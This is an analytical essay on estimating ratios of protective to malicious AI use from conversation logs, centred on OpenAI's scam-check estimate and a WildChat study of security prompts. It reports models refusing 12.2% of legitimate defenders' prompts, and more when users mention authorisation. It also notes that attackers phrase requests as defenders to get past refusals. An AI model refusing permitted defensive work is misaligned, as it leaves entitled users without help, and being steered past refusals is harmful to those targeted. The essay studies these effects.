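# Measuring Offensive and Defensive Use of AI from Usage Logs

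## What a usage ratio counts and what it would have to show

People use AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude both to protect themselves and others from harm and to cause it. For example, one person pastes in a suspicious text message and asks whether it is a scam, while another asks for help writing one. The companies that run these systems store both requests and can count them. A usage ratio is the number of protective uses divided by the number of malicious uses. In the best-known example, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it for scams.

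The ratio of protective to malicious uses is not enough to determine whether AI raises or lowers harm. That also depends on how much harm the average protective use prevents and how much the average malicious use adds. With three protective uses for every malicious one, AI lowers harm overall if the two amounts are about equal, but raises it if the average malicious use adds ten times as much harm as the average protective use prevents.

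### What a usage log holds and who can read it

A usage log is a stored record of what users asked a model and what it answered or did. For a chatbot, the log contains the text of each conversation and details such as the account, language and model version. The record ends with the conversation, so if someone asks about a suspicious message and then closes the window, the log doesn't show whether they went on to pay.

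Few people can read these records. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes usage data as concentrated in a handful of labs. Anthropic, which makes Claude, lets a small number of employees open conversations for limited purposes such as enforcing its rules. In 2026 it ran a pilot in which three outside groups, at Stanford, Oxford and the non-profit evaluator METR, each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations. The groups received descriptions of categories and the share of conversations in each, but not the conversations themselves.

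*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) is an example of what outsiders can do on these terms. The researchers chose 17 attributes of a conversation, including how consequential the task was, who directed the work and where the collaboration ran into friction. Anthropic then ran the analysis on 249,834 conversations. None of the attributes concerns whether the user meant to protect or to harm. A usage ratio exists only if someone with access to a log decides to measure it.

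A usage ratio also omits some kinds of use entirely. The pilot excluded business customers and software developers who connect to Claude directly, groups that probably include many security firms. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine, so the model's developer has no log of that use.

### From conversation to count

The best-documented way of turning a log into counts is Clio, a tool that Anthropic built so that its staff could study usage without reading conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, set out the method. (An update to the company's announcement, Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), gives the tool's name since August 2026 as Anthropic Insights.)

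An analyst first draws a random sample of either conversations or the model's replies. Sampling conversations gives each one the same chance of selection. Sampling replies, and then keeping one copy of each conversation, makes long conversations more likely to be selected. If scammers hold longer conversations than people who want a message checked, sampling replies will produce a lower usage ratio from the same log.

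The next step is to answer a fixed set of questions about every conversation in the sample. Each question covers one attribute of the conversation, which Tamkin and colleagues call a facet. A simple program can work out some facets, such as the number of turns. For the others, Claude reads the conversation and writes an answer of at most two sentences, leaving out names and other identifying details. For example, if a user pasted in a text message that appeared to come from a bank, Claude might write that the user's overall request was to find out whether a message was genuine.

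Software then converts each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers chosen so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. A standard algorithm, k-means, sorts the embeddings into clusters. Claude reads 50 summaries from each cluster and 50 of the nearest ones outside it, then names the cluster. It also arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from thousands of narrow topics up to a few dozen broad ones. The question about the bank message might end up in a cluster with a name like "check whether messages are scams", and the size of that cluster is the count. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

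A simpler method than clustering is to write a multiple-choice question and tally the answers. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) recommends this for measuring how common something is, because the boundaries between clusters are imprecise. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and a conversation that covers several topics, as roughly 10% of those on Claude.ai do, goes into only one cluster.

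Privacy protection also affects the counts. In a test on 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found private information in about 10% of the raw text, about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. Clio achieves this partly by discarding any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. It can therefore miss a single user planning something serious, even though it would count a thousand people asking about the same fake delivery notice. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, however consequential. *Urania* (2025) describes a similar pipeline, built on Google's Gemini, that adds differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the output barely changes when one record is added or removed. This gives stronger protection but makes rare misuse even harder to detect.

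Anthropic's safety staff follow different rules when they search for abuse. They switch off the size thresholds and can trace results back to individual accounts. This makes sense for enforcement, but a company could easily end up dividing a count from one procedure by a count from the other.

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues ran it on 19,476 artificial conversations covering 20 known topics and 15 languages, and it put 94% of them in the right category. On a second artificial set, covering 18 harmful or unethical topics, it got 84% right. They attribute the drop partly to Claude's tendency to avoid such material, which also made the test conversations worse, and partly to overlap between the categories. Staff then read 200 real conversations and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. They also rated how concerning each conversation was on a scale from 1 to 5, and their ratings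 had a rank correlation of 0.84 with Claude's, where 1 would mean that both ranked the conversations in the same order.

These are good results for sorting by topic. But a usage ratio depends on purpose, and Anthropic cautions that the published accuracy figures for clusters come from questions about topic. The company also describes a bias towards alarm. The instructions for naming clusters slightly favour names that describe harm clearly, and Claude tends to find a problem when asked to find one. Anthropic advises against using clusters to make strong claims about how common a harm is.

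### Protective, malicious and dual-use requests

A protective use is one meant to prevent, detect or repair harm, such as checking a suspicious message or fixing a flaw in software. A malicious use is one meant to harm others, even if the model refused or the plan failed. This second definition follows *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023), which defines misuse as the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes and so excludes accidents and incompetence. Anderljung and Hazell acknowledge that people will disagree about what is harmful, and they limit themselves to cases that large parts of society would condemn.

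Some definitions of defensive use include its effect as well as its purpose. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes defensive applications as systems that people design or use to protect, detect and respond, and adds that they make societies safer. Including that effect is a mistake when counting uses, because it assumes part of what the count is supposed to establish. A chatbot that wrongly tells someone a scam message is genuine has been used for protection but has made that person less safe.

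Many requests are dual-use, meaning that an attacker and a defender could both make them in the same words. Anderljung and Hazell give the example "what are the most effective ways to hack this network?" A criminal might ask this, and so might a security professional hired by the network's owner to test it. Whoever labels the log has to count each such request as offensive, count it as defensive, or leave it out. When there are many of these requests, that choice can affect the ratio more than anything else in the calculation.

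Uplift is what a person achieves with AI beyond what they would have achieved without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) applies the idea to harm, as the advantage a determined user gets from a model beyond what public documents, search engines and ordinary software provide. The idea applies equally well to protection, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that researchers also use the word for beneficial gains in ability. A scammer who would have written an equally good message by hand gets no uplift in persuasion, though perhaps some in speed. Checking a scam message with AI also gives no uplift to someone who would have deleted it anyway.

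The offense-defense balance is how far a technology favours attackers over defenders. The phrase comes from military studies, where, according to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), it refers to how much each side must invest to win. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists other meanings, including the extent of the damage and the difficulty of the task. A technology can favour attackers in one of these senses but not in another. For example, AI could make attacks easier to launch but also make most of them fail, which may reduce the damage. The extent of the damage is the relevant meaning when asking whether AI raises or lowers harm.

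### The accounting rule

Let *D* be the number of protective uses in some period and *M* the number of malicious uses. Let *b* be the average harm that a protective use prevents and *h* the average harm that a malicious use adds, both compared with a world without AI. The change in harm is then

net harm = *M* × *h* − *D* × *b*

AI lowers harm when this number is negative, which happens when *D* × *b* is greater than *M* × *h*. Provided that there is some malicious use and that protective uses do prevent some harm on average, one can divide both sides by *M* × *b*:

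*D* / *M* > *h* / *b*

On the left is the usage ratio. On the right is the break-even ratio, the usage ratio at which harm prevented equals harm added.

Both averages include every use counted, even the many that have no effect. If one scam check in a hundred prevents a $1,000 loss and the other 99 change nothing, then *b* is $10. Similarly, *h* includes requests that the model refused and messages that nobody answered.

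This example uses invented figures. There are 300 protective uses and 100 malicious ones, so the usage ratio is 3. The value of *b* is fixed at $10, and only the harm per malicious use varies.

| Case | *h* | Break-even ratio | Harm prevented | Harm added | Net harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each malicious use adds $20 | $20 | 2 | $3,000 | $2,000 | −$1,000 |
| Each malicious use adds $50 | $50 | 5 | $3,000 | $5,000 | +$2,000 |
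| 99 add nothing, one adds $12,000 | $120 | 12 | $3,000 | $12,000 | +$9,000 |

The usage ratio is 3 in all three cases, but AI lowers harm in the first and raises it in the other two. The last case has the worst result even though nearly every malicious attempt fails, because a single success determines the average. A minimum cluster size would also hide this kind of case.

The ratio doesn't measure scale either. If ten times as many people use AI on both sides in the second case, net harm rises from $2,000 to $20,000 but the ratio stays the same. A rising ratio also doesn't show that matters are improving, because *h* may be rising faster.

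Anderljung and Hazell published a closely related rule. Their Value Ratio is the number of misuses divided by the number of uses, multiplied by the average harm of a misuse divided by the average value of a use, and it breaks even at 1. If protective uses replace all uses in that formula, a Value Ratio below 1 is the same condition as a usage ratio above *h* / *b*. They wanted to decide when society should restrict what an AI system can do, so they were right to weigh every benefit, including those unrelated to safety. The rule here is narrower and covers only deliberate harm and protection.

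A comparison with a world without AI has to measure harm and protection against the same baseline. Suppose a scammer uses a chatbot to write a message that would have cost its recipient $500, and no scam would have reached that person without AI. The recipient pastes the message into a chatbot and is not taken in. AI has left this person where they would have been without it, so a correct account either charges $500 to the malicious use and credits $500 to the protective one, or enters zero for both. Entering zero for the scam because it failed and $500 for the check because it worked would wrongly show a gain. A surge in protective use can therefore be a sign of more malicious use. If AI fills people's phones with more convincing fakes, people will check more messages, and the rise in *M* will raise *D*.

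### What the log does not supply

To apply the rule, an analyst needs a common unit, correct labels, complete detection and the harm per use, none of which a usage log provides by itself.

A usage ratio depends on the unit being counted, which is easy to overlook. OpenAI's *Scam-Spotting and Stopping*, a company newsletter, gives a monthly number of messages for scam checks, and then compares people who protect themselves with attempts by scammers. Suppose ten scammers each hold three conversations of ten messages, and sixty people each hold one conversation of two messages to check something. The usage ratio is 60 to 10, or 6, if we count people; 60 to 30, or 2, if we count conversations; and 120 to 300, or 0.4, if we count messages. Any of these units works if *b* and *h* are averages over the same unit. A published ratio can't be compared with a break-even ratio if its two halves use different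 units or its unit isn't stated.

Correct labels depend on the user's intent, which Tamkin and colleagues say Clio cannot determine for certain. Anthropic's older safety filters, for example, sometimes flagged harmless programming questions about security as hacking attempts.

Missed cases distort the usage ratio unless a provider misses the same share of protective and malicious uses, and there is no reason to expect that it does. People checking a message have nothing to hide, while people planning harm may disguise their purpose or, as Tamkin and colleagues point out, spread the work over several models from different companies. A detection rate is the share of real cases that the provider finds. The true ratio of protective to malicious uses is the observed ratio multiplied by the detection rate for malicious uses and divided by the detection rate for protective uses. If a provider finds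 every protective use and a third of the malicious ones, a reported ratio of 3 corresponds to a true ratio of 1.

Harm per use is the hardest to measure because the log doesn't record it. Tamkin and colleagues list this as a fundamental limit of Clio, which analyses conversations and cannot show what people do afterwards. Better software would not help, since even a complete and perfectly labelled log would not record the loss that followed or the loss that would have followed without AI. Outside evidence is also sparse. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, find that individual cases of harm from AI-generated scams, fraud and blackmail are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remains limited. Experiments could measure what a model adds to an attacker's abilities, but *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* reports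 that existing experiments often have too few participants or lack a control group.

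## OpenAI's count of scam checks and scam attempts

The three-to-one estimate comes from Jack Stubbs, a former Reuters correspondent who leads OpenAI's work against scams and fraud. He is on the company's Intelligence and Investigations team, which finds and bans people who misuse its models. OpenAI published his estimate in at least four documents within about two weeks in the autumn of 2025, but their descriptions of what he counted conflict.

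### Versions of the estimate

The newsletter came first, in late September. In it, OpenAI also reported that scam checks account for around 15 million messages a month worldwide. On October 1, Stubbs spoke to the OpenAI Forum, a community of outside experts that the company runs. OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025) is the transcript of that talk, and Dreazen (2025) summarised it two days later for the Forum's website in *Event Recap*. The best-known version of the estimate is in OpenAI's October threat report, a published account of misuse that the company found and stopped. The report includes the estimate twice in the same words, and OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), the web edition of the scam chapter, uses the same wording.

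| Document | Protective side | Malicious side | Stated ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, newsletter | People protecting themselves | Attempts by scammers | 3 |
| OpenAI, talk, as first put | Interactions to detect scams | Interactions with scammers | Up to 3 |
| OpenAI, talk, as restated | People protecting themselves | Attempts by scammers | 3 |
| Dreazen, recap | Interactions to detect scams | Attempts by scammers | 3 |
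| OpenAI, threat report | Uses to identify scams | Uses for scams | Up to 3 |

One person can have many interactions with ChatGPT, and one scam attempt can take a single message or weeks of conversation. Stubbs switched from interactions to people in consecutive sentences of his talk, offering the count of people as a more accessible way to put it. The switch works only if the average person checking for scams has as many interactions as the average scam attempt involves. Scammers probably need more, because a scam check can take just one question and one answer, while some scammers in the threat report pasted in their targets' replies and asked ChatGPT to continue the conversation in the voice of a fake investment expert.

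The 15 million messages are all scam checks, and OpenAI has not published a matching count of messages from scammers. If the ratio does refer to messages, its maximum of three implies that scammers send at least 5 million a month.

OpenAI's policy paper on computer security, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026), repeats the count without the ratio. It says that users send over 15 million messages a month asking ChatGPT to check whether something is a scam. That sentence links to the September newsletter, so this is probably the old figure with "around" changed to "over". ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in mid-2025 and more than 900 million by April 2026. If scam checks had grown at the same rate, there would have been about 19 million a month. The meaning also changed slightly, because the newsletter said that scam checks "drive" 15 million messages, which could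 include follow-up questions, while the policy paper describes all 15 million as requests for a check.

OpenAI does not appear to have updated the ratio since. The summary and scam cases in its February 2026 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, do not include one. The company has continued to ban scammers, including a group in Poipet, Cambodia, that TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* covered in August 2026. But the estimate is more than a year old, and both ChatGPT and its users have changed a good deal since.

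### Three is the maximum

"Up to three" would be true if the real ratio were 3, and also if it were 1 or 0.5. At 0.5, scammers would be using ChatGPT twice as often as people checking for scams. OpenAI would probably not have chosen this wording if its low estimate were that bad, but it has not published a low estimate. (Taken literally, "three times more often" could even mean four times as often. Stubbs said "three times as many" in his talk, which settles that.)

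Because the figure is a maximum, it can show that the usage ratio is below the break-even ratio, but not that it is above it. If break-even were 5, a ratio of at most 3 would be enough to conclude that scam-related use of ChatGPT raises harm. If break-even were 2, the true ratio could be above or below it, so the figure wouldn't show whether such use raises or lowers harm.

Reporters soon dropped the "up to". According to Scripps News' *‘Evolution, not revolution’*, people now use the model to identify scams three times more often than to create them. This also narrows the malicious side, because scammers use ChatGPT for much besides creating scams. The headline of Geekflare's *AI Is Catching More Scammers Than Helping Them* turns a claim about ChatGPT into one about AI, and a count of questions into a count of scammers caught. The headline is also true only if the ratio is above 1, which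 "up to three" doesn't guarantee, although the article later quotes the original wording. OpenAI had already left out "up to" in its own newsletter and in the Forum recap.

### The same month in four units

The choice of unit can change the ratio of scam checks to scam attempts by far more than a factor of three. In a hypothetical month, one scam operation has 20 ChatGPT accounts, each with 50 conversations of 20 messages, and takes money from 400 people. In the same month, 3,000 other people each check something suspicious in a conversation of two messages, and 60 of them would otherwise have paid.

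| Unit | Protective | Malicious | Usage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 6,000 | 20,000 | 0.3 |
| Conversations | 3,000 | 1,000 | 3 |
| Accounts | 3,000 | 20 | 150 |
| Victims | 60 spared | 400 defrauded | 0.15 |

A company could truthfully describe this month as three to one in favour of protection, or as 150 to one. The row for victims comes closest to measuring harm, but a usage log can't provide that figure.

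The invented operation resembles a real one described in OpenAI's February 2026 report, a romance scam aimed at young men in Indonesia. It was very probably run from Cambodia and was likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month. A cluster of ChatGPT accounts and a single API customer were behind it. An API customer's own software sends requests directly to the model, and in this case it ran a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which could talk to targets without anyone typing into ChatGPT. This operation would add little to a count of accounts, and a count limited to ChatGPT, as OpenAI words its estimate, might miss the chatbot altogether. The number of victims is also uncertain, because OpenAI relied mainly on what the scammers typed and could not verify their claims.

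The malicious total also depends on what counts as using ChatGPT for a scam. One scam centre in the October report, probably in Myanmar, used it to organise schedules, draft internal announcements and assign desks and dormitory beds. These are all interactions with scammers, but many might not count as uses for scams, and none is an attempt to deceive anyone. Scammers mostly asked for simple work such as translation, so a narrow definition could remove much of the malicious total and raise the ratio without any change in behaviour.

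The count of protective use has a similar problem. OpenAI writes of people using ChatGPT "to identify scams", but it can only count people asking whether something is a scam. Some of the messages they ask about are genuine, and some of ChatGPT's answers are wrong. A scammer can also ask the same question about a draft of their own scam message.

### Scam checks as a share of other things

Fifteen million messages a month is about 500,000 a day. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* puts the total for mid-2025 at more than 2.5 billion messages a day, so scam checks were only about 0.02% of messages. More than 5% of messages concern health care, according to company data in Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). That share is about 250 times as large. Users also ask 1.6 to 1.9 million questions a week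 about health insurance, or 7 to 8 million a month, which is around half the number of scam-check messages.

The share of users is harder to estimate because OpenAI hasn't said how many people sent the 15 million messages. *How people are using ChatGPT*, also from OpenAI, gives 700 million weekly users for the same period. Even if each message came from a different person, only about 2% of users checked for a scam in a given month. If a typical check takes three messages, the figure falls to 0.7%. Both percentages are slightly too high, since more people use ChatGPT in a month than in a week. ChatGPT had grown to 1.2 billion weekly users by September 2026, according to a Russian news report, ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). Dividing the old 15 million by the new 1.2 billion would give a misleadingly low share, because nobody outside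 OpenAI knows how many checks there are now.

Surveys give much higher numbers. In a poll of 1,034 US adults by the firm TrueDot, which OpenAI cites in its newsletter, 36% said they had used AI to help spot a scam. This doesn't contradict the log, since respondents could count any AI tool and any time in the past. But Stubbs, citing a survey from the week before his talk, said that only 31% of the people who would welcome a free AI scam checker had thought of using a tool like ChatGPT as one. If both numbers come from the same poll, it is hard to see how more people could have used AI to check for scams than had thought of doing so. At the least, the answers depend heavily on how the pollster asks.

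The most informative denominator would be the number of scam messages people receive, but there seems to be no reliable worldwide count. As a cautious guess, if ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users in mid-2025 each received one scam message a week and nobody else received any, the total would be about 3 billion a month. Even if each of the 15 million messages to ChatGPT concerned a different real scam, people would have checked about one scam message in 200. The true exposure is probably much higher. *Now Available*, from the security company McAfee, reports that Americans spend 114 hours a year, or almost 19 minutes a day, working out what is real and what is fake online. McAfee has a reason to prefer a large number, because it was announcing its own scam checker, which runs inside ChatGPT. Still, most people evidently judge most suspicious messages without asking a chatbot.

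These denominators show how little of the scam problem passes through ChatGPT, though they don't change the ratio itself. Protective use therefore has room to grow, but a ratio measured on ChatGPT describes only a small part of the problem.

### What OpenAI has not published

OpenAI documents other counts of usage in some detail. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by company staff and outside economists, used an automated pipeline to sort a representative sample of conversations. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) states that its chart of how people's habits develop uses data from 0.1% of users who opened accounts between two given dates. A program called a classifier sorted their messages into 53 categories, and the company lists which users it excluded.

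For the scam estimate it has published none of the following:

- the classifier, or whatever other rule decided which uses were scam checks and which were scams;
- the sample, including whether it covered business customers and the API;
- the period, beyond Stubbs's remarks that his team did the analysis "over the last couple of weeks" and used current numbers;
- the bottom of the range, or any estimate of error;
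- the treatment of ambiguous requests, refused requests and scammers whom the company never found.

If OpenAI looked for scams in 1.5 million conversations, the size of the sample behind the usage study, sampling error would be small enough for a useful estimate of the ratio of scam checks to conversations with scammers. If scam checks make up the same share of conversations as of messages, the sample would contain about 300 of them. With a true ratio of 3, it would also contain about 100 conversations with scammers. Random variation in these counts would give a 95% range of roughly 2.4 to 3.8 for the ratio.

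Mislabelling matters much more because both kinds of use are rare. If the classifier found all 100 conversations with scammers but also wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in every 10,000, it would produce 150 false alarms in 1.5 million conversations. The malicious total would rise to 250, and the ratio would drop from 3 to 1.2. A similar rate of false alarms for protective use would raise the ratio. Without published error rates, an outsider can't tell whether the maximum of three reflects real uncertainty about how people behave or only the choice of classifier threshold.

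OpenAI's account of its methods gives another reason to doubt the ratio of scam checks to scam attempts. OpenAI says that a meaningful share of malicious activity falls in a "gray zone" of dual-use requests, such as translating a text or building a website, so investigators look for patterns in an actor's behaviour instead of judging each request alone. This is sensible for enforcement, but it suggests that OpenAI counts malicious use by investigating accounts and protective use by the wording of messages, since "is this a scam?" is easy to recognise. If so, the count misses scammers who only ask for translations and are never investigated, which makes the published ratio too high. Counting a banned scam centre's dormitory lists as malicious would lower the ratio. OpenAI has not said whether it corrected for either problem.

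Outsiders can't rebuild the estimate from the company's public data. OpenAI (2026) now runs a series called Signals, with regular statistics on who uses ChatGPT and for what. Its topics are broad, such as writing, practical guidance and technical help, and none covers scams. The chart with the 53 categories also excludes banned users, who matter most for a count of malicious use. Privacy is a fair reason to withhold conversations, but the same series includes totals for large groups with random noise added to protect individuals, and fifteen million messages a month is a large enough group to report that way.

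### A scam checker in every pocket

Stubbs relied less on the ratio than on a good argument about the future. In his talk, he said that an easy, reliable tool that everyone can use to check for scams will, in the long run, prevent far more harm than any number of bans.

A ban affects only one company's accounts, and scammers get around it. According to OpenAI, scam centres very often respond to a ban by changing some of their behaviour and trying to start again, and the people it bans increasingly seem to use several companies' models. A scam check can work on a message written with ChatGPT, with a competitor's model or by hand, so protective use can reduce losses from all scams, whereas malicious use of ChatGPT contributes only to some of them. A ratio of three scam checks to one scam attempt on one platform could therefore understate the benefit of protective use.

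OpenAI also has evidence that protection reaches people who encounter these scams. For every scam operation in the October report, its investigators found other users asking about the same scam and ChatGPT correctly identifying it. Most company statistics on protective use can't be used to link a defender to a particular attacker. The scammers seem to have gained little new capability. They used ChatGPT in schemes they already ran, mainly to translate and write faster. If many of them would have managed nearly as well without it, the average malicious use adds little harm, and even a modest ratio of scam checks to scam attempts could mean that ChatGPT prevents more harm than it adds.

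The last of these points is weaker than it looks, because speed and translation let an operation reach more people in more countries, and a scam that most recipients ignore needs that reach to make money. Stubbs told the Forum that the ordinary uses are in some ways more worrying than the deepfakes people imagine. One of the Cambodian operations used ChatGPT to write text messages, then sent them in bulk to American phone numbers. A single conversation can produce a message for thousands of people, while a scam check usually protects the person who asks and perhaps a relative.

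The finding about every operation also requires little, since one correct answer per operation would satisfy it. OpenAI doesn't say how many people asked about each scam, how often ChatGPT wrongly reassured them, or how many victims never asked. Only experiments can show whether people who receive a correct warning then keep their money.

Stubbs compares scam checks with bans, while the ratio compares them with scams. Even if he is right that checks prevent more harm than bans do, AI could still add more harm through scams than checks and bans together prevent. A company can also do both, as OpenAI does, and bans reduce the number of messages that people need to check.

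The argument depends most on who uses the tool and when. Someone who asks whether a message is a scam already suspects it, and many such people would not have paid anyway. The people who most need a check are those who trust the scammer. Stubbs divides a scam into the "ping" of first contact, the "zing" in which the scammer builds trust or panic, and the "sting" in which the scammer takes the money. At the ping, a strange text from an unknown number gives the target a reason to check. By the end of the zing, the target may see no reason to check or have no time to do so. McAfee puts the typical scam at about 38 minutes from start to finish.

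In the newsletter that gave the original estimate, OpenAI also announced a campaign with AARP, the American association for older people, to teach them to check for scams with ChatGPT, and invited readers to try a sample prompt. The campaign could raise the count of scam checks just because people try it out on messages they have already recognised as fakes. It would support Stubbs's case better if it reached people who don't yet think to ask ChatGPT. In the TrueDot poll, 78% of older Americans were concerned about scams, but only 16% had used AI to help spot one.

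## Independent studies of conversation logs and the problem of labelling intent

Researchers outside OpenAI can't check its estimate, but they can count protective and malicious requests in conversations that users agreed to make public. Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University did something similar in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, which examined what people ask chatbots about digital security and privacy, and how good the answers are. Their categories include both defensive and harmful requests, so their results also give a ratio between the two.

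### From 3.2 million conversations to 450 prompts

The prompts come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. Kim and colleagues started with 3.2 million conversations and dropped those that were not in English or were flagged as toxic. They treated each user message as a separate prompt. Then they removed duplicates, prompts longer than 7,000 characters, and prompts that opened with known jailbreak text (wording meant to trick a model into ignoring its rules). This left 1.7 million prompts.

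Language models then identified 14,727 prompts, just under 0.9% of the total, as being about security or privacy. Two models classified every prompt, and a third broke ties. Another model sorted the selected prompts into nine topics, such as account management and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or money), and could assign a prompt to more than one. The researchers drew 50 prompts at random from each topic and grouped these 450 by purpose. One researcher proposed the groups, and another checked and revised them until the two agreed.

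| Purpose | Prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 150 | 33.3% |
| The user's own account, platform or legal problem | 94 | 20.9% |
| Producing security-related text or software | 62 | 13.8% |
| Defensive action | 53 | 11.8% |
| Questions about the chatbot itself | 46 | 10.2% |
| Harmful or offensive requests | 31 | 6.9% |
| Incomprehensible, or no request | 14 | 3.1% |

The usage ratio is about 1.7, based on 53 defensive prompts and 31 harmful ones. Because both counts are small, random variation alone gives a 95% range of roughly 1.1 to 2.7.

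The researchers took 50 prompts from every topic regardless of its size, so this figure doesn't represent the 14,727 prompts as a whole. The 377 prompts about platform rules affect it as much as the 4,847 about network and system security. Weighting each topic by its size raises the ratio to about 2.5, with a range of roughly 1.6 to 4, mainly because the sample from the two largest topics contains 18 defensive prompts and no harmful ones. OpenAI's maximum of three falls inside this range, but this is weak support for the estimate because OpenAI counted only scams, while Kim and colleagues counted everything to do with security.

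The ratio also depends on which prompts are counted in each group. Of the 53 defensive prompts, 18 asked for replies that would waste a scammer's time, a hobby called scam-baiting. Without these 18 prompts, the unweighted ratio falls to 1.1. A few enthusiasts could have written most of them, because the sample is of prompts rather than people. None of the study's 22 narrower categories specifically covers asking whether a message is a scam, which is the use OpenAI counts.

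Other choices raise the ratio. Six of the harmful prompts were attempts to get around a platform's or organisation's restrictions, such as opening a private browsing window on a computer where the employer had disabled it. Few people would call that an attempt to harm others, and leaving out all six gives a ratio of 2.1. Some of the prompts about users' own problems also look protective, if repairing harm counts as protection. In 64 of them, the user was trying to understand or respond to an incident. Half of these were about platform rules, a topic where users mostly wanted to appeal a ban. Counting the other 32 as protective gives a ratio of 2.7.

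The general-knowledge prompts matter most because there are nearly twice as many of them as defensive and harmful prompts combined. Someone who asks how phishing works could be planning to do it or trying to avoid it. The ratio would be about 0.3 if all 150 served attackers and about 6.5 if they all served defenders. Both extremes are implausible because 43 of the prompts were mostly exam or certification questions that probably served neither attack nor defence. But even a modest imbalance towards one side would change the ratio by more than the sampling error does.

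Kim and colleagues also tested how well current models answer this kind of question, which affects how much harm a protective use prevents. They gave five models 270 real requests for advice, ten times each. Three of those models then graded all the answers against checklists the researchers had reviewed. Two of the graders, GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1, gave their own answers the highest average marks, so the researchers averaged the scores of all three. GPT 5.5 averaged at least 7 out of 10 on 98% of the prompts, compared with 47% for Llama 4, an open-weight model. A count of protective uses treats the two models' answers as equal. Even strong models were sometimes inconsistent. When asked whether a site using HTTPS is safe, Claude 4.7 gave two highly rated answers that contradicted each other about what HTTPS guarantees.

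### Who is in a public log

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected the conversations in *WildChat* by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through Hugging Face, a website popular with AI developers. Users didn't need an account, but they had to agree to let the researchers record and publish their chats. The first release covers April 2023 to May 2024 and holds about a million conversations from about 205,000 internet addresses, of which about 22% were in the United States, 16% in Russia and 10% in China. Kim and colleagues used a later, larger release, and they warn that its users are probably more interested in technology than the general public is.

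The consent form probably keeps out serious users on both sides. A company's security team can't paste confidential records into a chatbot that publishes them, and a scam centre has little reason to publish its plans. A retired person who wants to check a strange text message is unlikely to find the site. But free and anonymous access to GPT-4 may have attracted people who wanted to misuse it casually.

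The choice of whose conversations to study can affect the results more than any other. Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation classifier, a program that flags offensive or unsafe text, on several public collections. It flagged 6.05% of users' messages in WildChat, nearly 40 times the share in ShareGPT (0.16%), a collection of conversations that people had chosen to share.

The filters that Kim and colleagues applied before counting probably removed more malicious prompts than protective ones, which would make their ratio of protective to malicious prompts too high. The effect may be small, though. Sexual content accounted for 88.51% of the user messages that OpenAI's classifier flagged in the first release, and a politely worded request for a scam message might not trigger a toxicity filter.

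### Requests that read the same from either side

Even a log that represented all users perfectly would contain requests whose purpose nobody can determine from the text. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to scan a private codebase for common security flaws. The person asking may own the code or may have stolen it. Scam-baiting is another example, because scam-baiters and scammers both want convincing emails from people who don't exist.

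Users sometimes state their purpose, but an attacker can state a false one. One prompt in the Carnegie Mellon sample told the chatbot to act as a security consultant and asked for a long list of browser exploits "so we can review and fix them". Kim and colleagues discuss it among the harmful requests, because an attacker could use the list. They may be right about this user, but a real consultant could have written the same prompt.

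OpenAI's "gray zone" consists of requests like these, and the company's October 2025 threat report shows how ordinary they can be. One group of Korean-language accounts asked for help converting browser extensions for Apple's app store and for a sample privacy policy. Any software developer might ask for either. OpenAI connected the accounts to hacking partly because its findings overlapped with a security company's report on a malware campaign. A classifier given only a single conversation would not have that evidence.

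Refusals make intent harder to label. OpenAI reports that its models consistently refused openly malicious requests, and that the hackers it banned mostly made requests that looked innocent and probably used the results maliciously elsewhere. As models get better at refusing, attackers have more reason to word their requests as a defender would, which leaves a classifier with less evidence of intent.

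Researchers can measure how often an automatic system mistakes defenders for attackers only if they know each request's purpose from something other than its wording. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) used 2,390 prompts, all from defenders, collected at a competition where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused or deflected 12.2% of the prompts. The rate was 30.5% for prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% for the rest.

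The models refused prompts that mentioned authorisation more often than those that didn't (21.8% versus 11.6%). Prompts that mention authorisation may concern more sensitive tasks, so Campbell and colleagues also reworded those prompts to remove the mention, and the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The models seem to have learned to associate claims of permission with deception.

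Suppose a provider counted refusals as malicious requests, and its model refused every malicious request and 12.2% of protective ones. A log with 3,000 protective and 1,000 malicious requests would then appear to contain 2,634 protective and 1,366 malicious ones, a ratio of 1.9 instead of 3. Newer models may refuse fewer protective requests than those from 2024. Refusals also don't exactly measure intent, since a model may refuse because an answer would be dangerous whoever received it.

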